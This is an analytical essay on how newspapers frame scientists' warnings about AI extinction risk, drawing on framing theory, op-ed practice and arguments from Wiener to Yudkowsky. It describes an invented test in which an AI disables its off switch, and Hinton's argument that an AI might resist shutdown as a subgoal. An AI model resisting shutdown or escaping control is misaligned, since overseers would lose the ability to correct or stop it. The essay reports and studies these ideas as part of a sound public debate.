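# Scientists and Columnists on the Danger of AI, and How Press Framing Affects Regulation

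## How framing works and what happens to a scientist's claim in a newspaper

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that would otherwise require human thought. Some of the researchers who created its current methods now warn that future systems could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, a fear that a few scientists had already voiced for decades. Other researchers think the warnings are overblown and worry more about the harm AI already does. Most citizens and legislators follow the dispute through newspapers and broadcasters, so a scientist's claim reaches them after reporters, opinion editors and headline writers have worked on it.

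Communication researchers use the term "framing" for selecting some aspects of an issue so that a text suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what people should do about it. "Agenda-setting" is the press's influence on which issues people think are important, rather than on what they think about them.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Superintelligence would make this more likely, though it might also happen with a less capable system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. Present harms are the damage AI already does or is about to do, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and surveillance.

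These categories overlap. In May 2023, the BBC article *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* listed disaster scenarios from the website of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They included chemical weapons designed with drug-discovery software, misinformation that destabilizes society, regimes that use AI for surveillance and censorship, and human dependence on machines. None of these scenarios requires an AI system to escape its owners' control. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI also spoke to the BBC about misinformation, but as a risk closer to the present. A writer can present the same fact as a step toward catastrophe or as a reason to focus on something other than catastrophe.

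### Framing and agenda-setting

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) lists four functions of framing: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgment and recommending a remedy. His example is American news of foreign affairs during the Cold War. Journalists presented certain events abroad, such as civil wars, as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. One sentence can perform several of these functions, many sentences perform none, and a frame need not include all four.

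What a writer leaves out can matter as much as what the writer includes. Entman recalls that before the Gulf War of 1991, American politicians and journalists debated whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first. Leading politicians tacitly agreed not to propose negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so by ordinary news standards it was not newsworthy. Without publicity, negotiation could win few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

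The best-known experiment on framing comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose results Entman reports. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die, while program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C. All four programs have an expected 200 survivors, so only the wording can explain the reversal.

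Newspapers rarely provide so clean a case. If one writer presents AI as a route to new medicines and another presents it as a route to extinction, they give their readers different information, and ordinary persuasion may be enough to explain any disagreement between those readers. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, complained that many studies mix framing and persuasion in this way, and warned that a definition of framing broad enough to cover every such difference explains nothing that persuasion did not already explain. Entman's definition is one of the broad ones. It works well for describing texts, but, as Entman also pointed out, finding a frame in an article does not show that the article changed any reader's mind. Readers bring their own ideas, and may overlook a point the writer emphasized or focus on one in the last paragraph.

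The founding evidence for agenda-setting is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), a survey of 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then sorted the answers, along with the political news in the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town, into 15 categories. On the main issues, the emphasis in major news items and the emphasis among voters had a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw cautioned that this did not prove the press had influenced voters. They had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and both could have been following the candidates.

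Scheufele and Tewksbury wrote that agenda-setting affects whether people think about an issue, while framing affects how they think about it. Agenda-setting works because heavy coverage makes an issue easy to recall. A frame leads readers to think that one idea bears on another, for instance that a tax should be judged by its effect on unemployment. They suspected that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing requires some attention. If that is right, a person who glances at extinction headlines for a week might come to rank AI higher among the world's problems without forming any view about what causes the danger or what to do about it. Maxwell McCombs, however, later argued that framing is only a finer kind of agenda-setting, in which the press makes parts of an issue prominent instead of the whole.

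Writers take most of their frames from a common stock, which Entman treats as part of a society's culture. For AI, that stock may be small. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The academics repeatedly said that stories about AI go to extremes, in which it either solves intractable problems or takes over, and that few show how people use it day to day. These were the impressions of people who had been asked to name the dominant stories, and the researchers did not count any articles.

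### Who writes what in a newspaper

A scientist's warning may appear in four kinds of newspaper article. In a news report, a staff reporter describes events and what people said about them, and must be impartial. An editorial gives the newspaper's opinion as an institution and is usually unsigned. An op-ed is an opinion article by an outside author, such as a scientist. A column is an opinion article that the same author writes regularly. The Boston Globe's *What is the difference between a reporter, editor and columnist* explains that the paper's columnists can write almost anything they want, though editors must still approve their columns.

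Op-eds are named for their place in print, opposite the editorial page. The New York Times now calls them guest essays. It wants them to differ from, and often challenge, its own reporters, columnists and editorials, according to its rules for contributors, *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*. The newspaper publishes about two dozen a week and employs more than a dozen columnists, according to Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press. So a single newspaper can report a warning about AI, dismiss it in a column and print a professor's rebuttal in the same week without being inconsistent.

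Editors usually write the headlines for both news and opinion articles. News reporters rarely see theirs in advance, according to an article in Columbia Journalism Review. *Science Writers and Headlines*, from the National Association of Science Writers, says this is because a headline has to fit the layout, which can change between editions. The association also calls headlines a frequent source of misunderstanding between scientists and the media. A section editor or copy editor writes most opinion headlines too, according to The Dispatch's *The Writer of This Article Also Wrote This Headline and That's Rare*. This makes little difference for an editorial, because the text and the headline both express the newspaper's view, but it matters more for an outside author.

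The division of labor between reporters and editors is looser online. A reporter at The Day explained in *Is this a good headline?* that reporters there now suggest headlines for their stories, and the editor who posts a story often keeps the suggestion. The New York Times tests headlines on its homepage. In a passage quoted in *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (tjcx, 2021), the newspaper describes showing half of its readers one headline and half another for about half an hour, then keeping the one that attracted more readers. This test measures a headline's appeal, so its accuracy depends on the editors who wrote it.

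### The roles open to a scientist

The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles scientists can take in relation to public debate. The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy, though Pielke doubts that anyone can do this for long, given how research is funded. The science arbiter answers factual questions from decision makers, typically on an expert committee. The issue advocate tries to narrow society's choices, often to one. The honest broker clarifies the available options or adds to them, and leaves the choice to others. Pielke compares this last role to a travel website that shows customers every flight they could take without telling them which to book.

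The op-ed suits the issue advocate. The Deseret News guide for contributors, *Submit a letter to the editor or op-ed*, quotes the columnist Bret Stephens, who wrote that an op-ed is not "a weighing up of alternative views" and needs a clear thesis. Weighing up alternatives is close to what the honest broker does. According to Georgetown University Library's advice to faculty, John Timpane, a former opinion editor at the Philadelphia Inquirer, listed op-eds that make predictions or issue warnings among the three kinds he was most likely to publish. A scientist could still use an op-ed to explain a finding, and the Times invites experts to present findings and clarify the news. But Pielke thinks arbitration and honest brokering are best left to committees, since a single expert seldom knows everything relevant and has biases like anyone else.

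Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Op-eds are labeled as opinion and quotations in news reports are not, so a professor who says that "the science" requires a certain law is harder to recognize as an advocate in a news report than on the opinion page.

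### From a research finding to an op-ed

Suppose a computer scientist tests whether an AI system will let people switch it off. In 12 of 200 trials, or 6 percent, the system disables the switch. All 12 occur when its instructions say to finish the task at any cost. With so few trials, the true rate under those test conditions could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10 percent. The scientist publishes all of this in a paper and would like a wider public to know about it.

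The article first needs a link to a news event. UMass's *How to Write an Op-Ed Article*, a guide for academics, advises a cancer researcher to begin with the celebrity who died yesterday. The Washington Examiner, in its *Guidelines for submitting an op-ed* (2026), asks for a cover letter explaining why the thesis is relevant to the news cycle. The scientist therefore waits until a large company releases a new model and opens with the release. Readers then think of that company's product, even though the experiment may have used a different system.

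The writer must then shorten the study to fit the newspaper's limit, which is roughly 600 words at the Washington Examiner, 700 at the Deseret News, and between 800 and 1,200 at the Times. The study itself may have needed ten times as many. The UMass guide warns academics that editors will not take the time to shorten a long article for them, and advises them to make a single point and put it at the top. The instruction to finish at any cost and the margin of error each take a sentence or two to explain, so they are obvious candidates for removal.

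Advice on tone also encourages writers to drop qualifications. Loyola University Chicago tells its op-ed writers to forget objectivity, delete words such as "apparently" and project confidence. A result that held "in 6 percent of trials under one kind of instruction" can become "AI systems already resist attempts to switch them off" without anyone intending to mislead.

Editors do restore some omitted facts. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Editing* (Shipley, 2005) describes the process at the Times, where David Shipley then ran the op-ed page. Editors checked facts and quotations, asked about leaps of logic, and would not let an author ignore news reports that contradicted the argument. For example, a critic of the police could not write that they had no reason to change their tactics if violence in the town was rising. The newspaper now also asks authors for a copy of the essay with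 a source for each factual claim. These checks should catch a wrong number, but they are less likely to catch a missing condition, because the statement that AI systems have resisted being switched off in laboratory tests is true and the scientist can cite the paper that shows it.

A research paper can end with a request for more trials, or with several explanations that the data do not yet separate. An article with Stephens's clear thesis also needs a demand that a legislator could act on, such as requiring every company to pass a shutdown test before it releases a model. Other options include voluntary testing, liability for damage, and doing nothing until someone repeats the experiment. Pielke defines an issue advocate as someone who narrows the options in this way, which is hard to avoid in 700 words.

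Last, an editor writes the headline. Shipley's most important rule was that no op-ed went to press until its author had approved it, and every change was a suggestion. Yet Shipley's account of the process, from the contract to the final approval, does not mention the headline. The Washington Examiner lets authors propose one, but the newspaper acknowledged in *Let's stop arguing with headlines that the writer didn't write* (2014) that writers who do so often expect an editor to replace it. The article, which used examples from the Times op-ed page, added that an editor sometimes writes a headline that the author neither argued for nor believes. In the invented case, the scientist might find the study under the headline "AI Is Learning to Refuse the Off Switch", even though no AI system in the study learned anything between the first trial and the last.

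### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety tried to avoid most of this by limiting its warning to one 22-word sentence. The *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, 2023, reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign.

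Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. A menu of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter that called for a specific measure, a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models, but few of them came from the leading companies. An online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, said the new text was meant to open up discussion and move extinction risk further into the range of views that people treat as respectable. This is an agenda-setting aim, since the organizers wanted to get the subject onto the public agenda and left its details for later.

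Their sentence still has a frame, though an incomplete one. The table applies Entman's four functions to that sentence, the Times headline, and the opening sentence of a report by the radio network MPR News, *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023).

| Function | The statement | Headline above Roose's report | First sentence at MPR News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Extinction from AI | A "risk of extinction" that AI "poses" | AI that takes control over humans or destroys the world |
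| Cause | None beyond "AI" | None beyond "A.I." | Systems that could soon be smarter and more powerful than people |
| Moral judgment | Implied by "should": neglect would be wrong | At most a hint, since the industry is warning about its own product | Implied by "it is time" |
| Remedy | A higher priority, with no measure named | None | Limits on AI |

The Times headline writer kept the risk but left out the call to reduce it. The signatories had asked for a certain level of effort, whereas the headline, using quotation marks, presented AI as posing the risk now. Roose's first sentence was milder, saying the technology "might one day" pose an existential threat. The MPR News report added details instead. Its opening included a mechanism and a policy, neither of which is in the 22-word statement. Hendrycks had wanted to keep both out so that people with different views could sign.

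Headline writers elsewhere made different choices from the same material. The BBC kept the uncertainty, writing that AI "could lead to extinction". That morning, a local New York broadcaster ran the Associated Press report under the headline *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (Associated Press, 2023). By late afternoon The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, had published a version of the agency's report under a softer headline, *Experts: AI raises the risk of extinction* (O'Brien, 2023), with the call to make the matter a priority in a second line. Local editors may have written both headlines, so the change does not prove that the agency reconsidered its wording. Only the Guardian put the call in the headline itself, with *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023).

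A less obvious change turned a comparison of priorities into a comparison of risks. The statement puts work against extinction from AI on the same list as work against pandemics and nuclear war, without claiming that the risks are equally large. Fortune ran Bove (2023), *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, under a headline that described a risk of extinction "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare". The Center for AI Safety had already made the same change in its own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the coverage in similar terms. He told reporters that people would be concerned by reports that AI poses existential risks "like pandemics or nuclear wars" and that the government was looking at the matter carefully.

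The news reports gave critics different amounts and kinds of space. Roose gave unnamed skeptics one short paragraph. The BBC put the view that the fears were overblown near the top and named three critics, including Renieris. Entman distinguishes between scattering some opposing facts through a report and presenting a rival frame, and Renieris came close to the latter, lacking only a remedy. She described the problem as automated decisions that are biased and that nobody can contest. She blamed companies that had trained their systems on other people's work, and judged that they had moved wealth and power from the public into a few private hands. None of this appeared in the headline, which had room for only one frame.

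Within two days, one of the signatories, the well-known computer security writer Bruce Schneier, objected to the coverage. In a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he quoted the headlines from the Times and the BBC and called the coverage surprising. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," Schneier wrote. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, deserving serious attention but not panic, and had read the statement that way. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". Schneier also agreed with three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who supposed, without citing a survey, that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off.

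The complaint is only partly fair to the headline writers. They dropped the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which was the part Schneier cared about, but they did not invent the extinction risk. The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" implies that the risk exists, and anyone who signed a demand to mitigate it accepted that, whatever they had in mind. Schneier's own reading, that the risks are similar, also went beyond the wording. It was closer to Fortune's headline than to the sentence on the Center's website, except that Schneier did not count pandemics and nuclear war as threats to the whole species. Schneier conceded most of this, writing that the word "extinction" had deserved more attention than the comparisons, and resolved to learn not to sign group statements.

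## The case for warning the public that AI may escape control

The 22-word statement of May 2023 named a risk of extinction without explaining how AI could cause it. Other texts explain how, and the oldest appeared more than sixty years ago. Their writers all fear that people will build machines more capable than themselves, fail to control them, and get no second chance. They disagree about how likely this is and what to do about it, and some of the earliest writers did not write for the general public.

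### Who gave the warning, and to whom

In a 1951 British radio talk, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the possibility that a machine could think more intelligently than people do (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even if people could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, Turing added, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled."

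Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his 1956 autobiography, he wrote that he had decided he had to give up secrecy and tell everyone about the dangers of the new machines. According to *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), The New York Times invited him in 1949 to describe the coming machine age, asked for a rewrite and never printed the result. A 1950 newspaper story, which the blog Afflictor has transcribed, did report a warning from Wiener, but it was about robot factories taking over routine work.

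Early warnings that machines might escape control were written for specialists. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appeared in Science, a research journal. Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) for a book series on computing. Good gave the warning little emphasis. He opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he mentioned control only as a condition near the end of a short argument.

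Bill Joy brought the subject to a large general readership with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in the magazine Wired. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where he designed processors and software. He had never worked on AI and called himself a generalist on its dangers. He wrote that his unease began in a hotel bar in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them. The article covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) as well as robots. Joy repeated its concerns on CNN, and Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was getting "a lot of buzz".

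In 2014 the Independent, a British newspaper, published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an op-ed by four scientists. Only Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a textbook on AI, worked in the field. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, yet the newspaper named only Hawking in the headline. The scientists complained that few people outside four nonprofit institutes did serious research on the risks. The University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned in its own announcement that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of one of these institutes, but the newspaper's note about the writers did not.

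Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay appeared in TIME in March 2023. He had been working on superintelligence since 2001, according to Business Insider, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.

Geoffrey Hinton's warning had a different kind of news value because he had helped invent the technology. CBS News reported that he left Google in 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI. He announced his resignation in the New York Times, then told Reuters that AI had become a bigger threat than climate change. Loss of control was only part of his message. Fortune (2023) reported that by October his biggest immediate worry was unemployment, and that he wanted governments to promise not to build battlefield robots.

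Yoshua Bengio has also continued to warn of extinction. The Fortune headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, put the danger within ten years. In October 2026, Bengio urged employees who care about safety to leave the companies that build the most advanced AI. Andrea Miotti, by contrast, is a campaigner who founded and runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for a ban. Miotti published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) in TIME that September.

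### The argument in four premises

These authors' case for public alarm has four premises: companies are trying to build superintelligence, nobody knows how to control it, a failure could not be undone, and competition keeps companies from slowing down on their own, so the pressure has to come from outside. In the table, "argued" means the author gives reasons for a premise, and "stated" means the author only asserts it.

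| Text | Companies are building it | Nobody can control it | Failure is permanent | Outside pressure is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener (1960) | Absent | Argued | Argued, for war | Absent |
| Good (1965) | Absent | Raised as a condition | Absent | Absent |
| Joy (2000) | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Hawking and others (2014) | Assumed | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Yudkowsky in TIME (2023) | Assumed | Argued | Argued | Argued |

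The first premise used to be the hardest to defend. Hawking and his co-authors could point only to self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy! and assistants such as Siri. They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, which means that superintelligence is possible, but not that it is near. Good expected a sudden jump, which he called an "intelligence explosion". In a passage reprinted in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Today companies supply much of the evidence themselves. The AI researcher Connor Leahy told Canadian legislators that the companies' research departments advertise superintelligence as their primary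 goal, as openparliament.ca records.

Wiener still gives one of the clearest arguments for the second premise. He argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. His counterexample was a checkers program that recorded past games and adjusted the importance it gave to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, who no longer understood many of the steps behind a move. Wiener wrote that if a machine like this also acts faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

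Wiener's other reason is that people need to be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, the unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points, if the rules of the game differ from what the country wants.

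None of this shows that a machine would resist correction. The bottle factory does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off. Hinton's argument is meant to fill that gap. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his claim that an AI system may derive subgoals, intermediate steps toward the goal its users gave it, and that some of these could lead it to want to get rid of people. Suppose a company tells a system to finish a long project. The system cannot finish if somebody switches it off, so preventing a shutdown would help it reach its goal, whatever the project is.

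Yudkowsky goes further in TIME. He argues that modern systems consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system care about human beings. An AI that does not care about people and is much more capable than they are, he argues, will most likely use their atoms for something else. Much of the dispute is about that last step. A reader can accept that engineers do not know how to make an AI care about people and still doubt that an uncaring AI would exterminate them. The system might pursue only narrow goals, for instance, or have little to gain from seizing resources. Yudkowsky supports the step mainly by comparison with a ten-year-old playing a top chess program, or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. These comparisons show who would win a conflict, but not that one would occur.

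His defense of the third premise is stronger. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if a superintelligent system kills everyone, nobody is left to learn. The builders would have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls "the first really critical try". Wiener had similarly argued that a machine cannot learn to fight a nuclear war from experience, because enough experience to teach it would probably have wiped out humanity.

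The claim that the first serious AI failure will be the last is weaker if smaller failures come before it, because engineers and legislators can learn from those. Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher, long believed that the technology would advance gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he nevertheless saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Other advocates seem to expect an intermediate disaster. In November, Hinton told Channel 4 News that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming, in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. People survived Chernobyl and changed how they ran reactors. Miotti does not want governments to wait for "another warning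 shot", which suggests that the first has already come. These warnings support acting early, but they fit poorly with the claim that the first serious failure will be the last.

The fourth premise explains why these writers appeal to the public and not only to their colleagues. Joy took it from the history of the atomic bomb. Physicists began the project because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought this was largely because of momentum. He feared a stronger momentum in robotics, where companies were competing for enormous profits and "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers". When people told him that experts had already written about these dangers, he asked whether their writing had reached anyone.

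Yudkowsky writes that many AI researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because they believe others would carry on if they quit. Hinton says their employers are focused on short-term profits rather than on where AI will lead, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*. Bengio has called on these researchers to resign, but resigning will probably change little unless enough of them leave together or their departure draws attention.

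This premise also creates a problem for the remedy, because if rivalry stops companies from holding back, rivalry between countries could stop governments too. Miotti answers, in the subtitle of *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true of any government convinced that it could not control such AI, but a government that thought it could would want to build it. The fourth premise therefore depends on governments accepting the second.

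### Bombs, aliens and percentages

The comparison with nuclear weapons conveys the scale of the danger, provides an example of scientists who regretted their work, and suggests that treaties can help. Joy used it in all three ways and acknowledged its limits. In 1945 governments could largely separate military from commercial uses of the atom, and could detect a test by its radioactivity. They could do neither with the technologies that worried him. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favor of a treaty, adds that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and that making AI more powerful also makes it more dangerous. The comparison is therefore better at showing that countries can cooperate against a shared danger than at showing how they would do so with AI.

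The best-known passage of the 2014 op-ed is Russell's story about a message from aliens. A superior alien civilization writes to say that it will arrive in a few decades. People would not reply, the authors wrote, "OK, call us when you get here". In the version published in the Huffington Post that April, which Wei quotes in *We should take Skynet seriously*, the aliens send a text message. Russell has since retold the story with an e-mail.

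The comparison is clever because it shows that people would be wise to prepare even if they didn't know what the aliens wanted or exactly when they would land. But AI, unlike the aliens, will arrive only if people build it. The comparison therefore supports preparation, the remedy of 2014, much better than it supports a ban. When Yudkowsky asked readers to picture "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", he placed it inside computers that people were free to turn off or never build. Hinton expressed this difference directly in October 2026 when he said, "We're creating alien beings," a remark that Constantin (2026) used as a headline.

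Hinton also compares AI to a tiger cub. In an interview covered by Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said that anyone who raises one should worry unless they know it will not turn on them when it grows up. This puts the burden of proof on the owner. It also assumes that AI is more like a tiger than a calf, which the skeptics deny.

Some warnings give a probability, which seems more exact than comparing AI to an animal. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". In late 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. Semafor reported that in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 percent, a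 figure the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had given, "seems a not unreasonable estimate". The next month Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

These numbers measure different things. Leslie's covers every cause of extinction, and Kurzweil's covers several technologies. Hinton's two figures could mislead a reader about whether he has become more or less worried. Hubinger's estimate was for a single decade. If Hinton meant a decade too, and the risk stayed constant, 10 percent per decade would come to about 27 percent over 30 years, more than the upper end of his earlier range.

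According to Joy's article, physicists worried before the first atomic test that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Hinton's 10 percent estimate is more than 30,000 times as high, but it is a personal judgment, not based on a comparable physical calculation. It still has some value, since people must often act on the judgment of those who know a subject best.

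A single estimate of the risk of extinction does not show the reasoning behind it. One person might see an 80 percent chance that companies build superintelligence, a 50 percent chance that they then cannot control it, and a 25 percent chance that this kills everyone, which multiply to 10 percent. Another might be certain that superintelligence would kill everyone but see only a 10 percent chance that anyone builds it. Both would give a reporter the same figure, though the first has much more reason to fund research on control.

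### From research to prohibition

In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors wanted more research but did not propose slowing AI down, and they expected "incalculable benefits" as well as risks. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026.

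Each remedy rests on a different view of the second premise. People who ask for research assume that scientists can learn to control AI before it becomes too powerful. Those who want a pause think scientists are falling behind but could catch up with a little more time. Those who want a ban think that control is very far away, or that companies cannot be trusted to wait for it. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, because he thought control would take much longer. He estimated that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about 30 years.

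Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues that if researchers can offer only probable solutions, their work makes it easier to continue toward a system that nobody can reliably control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted in the article, accepts that the solutions will only be probable but thinks they may be better than nothing.

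Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. He thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one, under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict (Good, 1962). Fourteen years before the Independent op-ed, Joy called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. He was encouraged that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, before most countries agreed to a treaty in 1972. He expected relinquishment to involve inspections on an unprecedented scale and to meet strong resistance over the loss of privacy and trade secrets.

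Hinton's position has also changed. In August 2025 he wanted companies to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care for people instead of seeking power over them, according to Fortune (2026). This engineering solution assumes that companies will keep building AI. By October 2026 he had joined 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI, Constantin reported.

Some who wanted to restrain AI in 2026 did not want to ban it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a grim 2025 forecast, thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, however, wanted an immediate pause and a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, proposed that Britain ban superintelligence at home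 first and then recruit other countries.

Yudkowsky was unusually explicit about enforcement. His essay in TIME proposes an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or armies, a limit on the computing power used to train any system, and a register of every specialized chip sold. It says countries should be willing to destroy a forbidden data center in a country outside the agreement by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied two days later that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. In his view, law always rests on force, and he had only been honest about the consequences of enforcing it.

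That honesty did little for the argument's reception. According to a comment on an online forum's copy of the essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, it came up at a White House press briefing. Another commenter there treated the call for strikes as a warning about reckless moral reasoning. Later advocates of a ban tend to choose gentler comparisons. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* answers critics by arguing that governments already ban chemical weapons and limit nuclear ones without becoming totalitarian. Miotti discussed tobacco regulation in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. Those comparisons make a ban look normal, but chemical weapons have few civilian uses and nobody expects cigarettes to advance medicine. A ban on superintelligence would give up benefits that its supporters,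 including those who wrote in 2014, have described as immense.

### Is it science fiction?

Many people first met the idea of machines escaping control in a novel or film. The 2014 op-ed invited that comparison by opening with the film Transcendence, then in theaters, and had to argue in its first paragraph that it would be a mistake to dismiss intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". Wei's title went further by naming Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films.

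An idea's appearance in fiction is not evidence for or against it. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction had raised the problem of control, and he thought the genre was sometimes worth taking seriously. Wiener used older stories as illustrations rather than predictions, to show how a machine could do exactly what people asked for and not what they wanted. In one, a magician's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and does not know how to stop it. In another, a man wishes for £200 on a magic paw and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener made the same point with his bottle factory example, which involves no magic.

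The objection is stronger against particular scenarios. Joy thought it quite likely that within 20 years engineers would find a way to build "assemblers", machines that construct almost anything from molecules, and he feared that runaway versions could destroy the biosphere. No one had built them by 2020, when the 20 years ended. Yudkowsky's essay includes an AI that e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build new forms of life or molecular factories. Readers can reasonably doubt each step, which weakens one account of how an AI might kill everyone but leaves open whether people could control a system more capable than they are.

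Skeptics can also no longer object that such machines exist only in films. When Nolan reported Hinton's tiger comparison in April 2025, Hinton was already pointing to the rapid progress of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the danger with Yudkowsky, addressed the objection in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, for the news site Zeteo. The editors announced that a reply by the technology critic Paris Marx, a skeptic, would follow the next day.

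### Does alarm make people give up?

Critics also worry that people who are told that everyone will probably die may decide that nothing they do matters. Yudkowsky gave grounds for this worry in a note added to his essay, where he said he did not expect governments to adopt his plan and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

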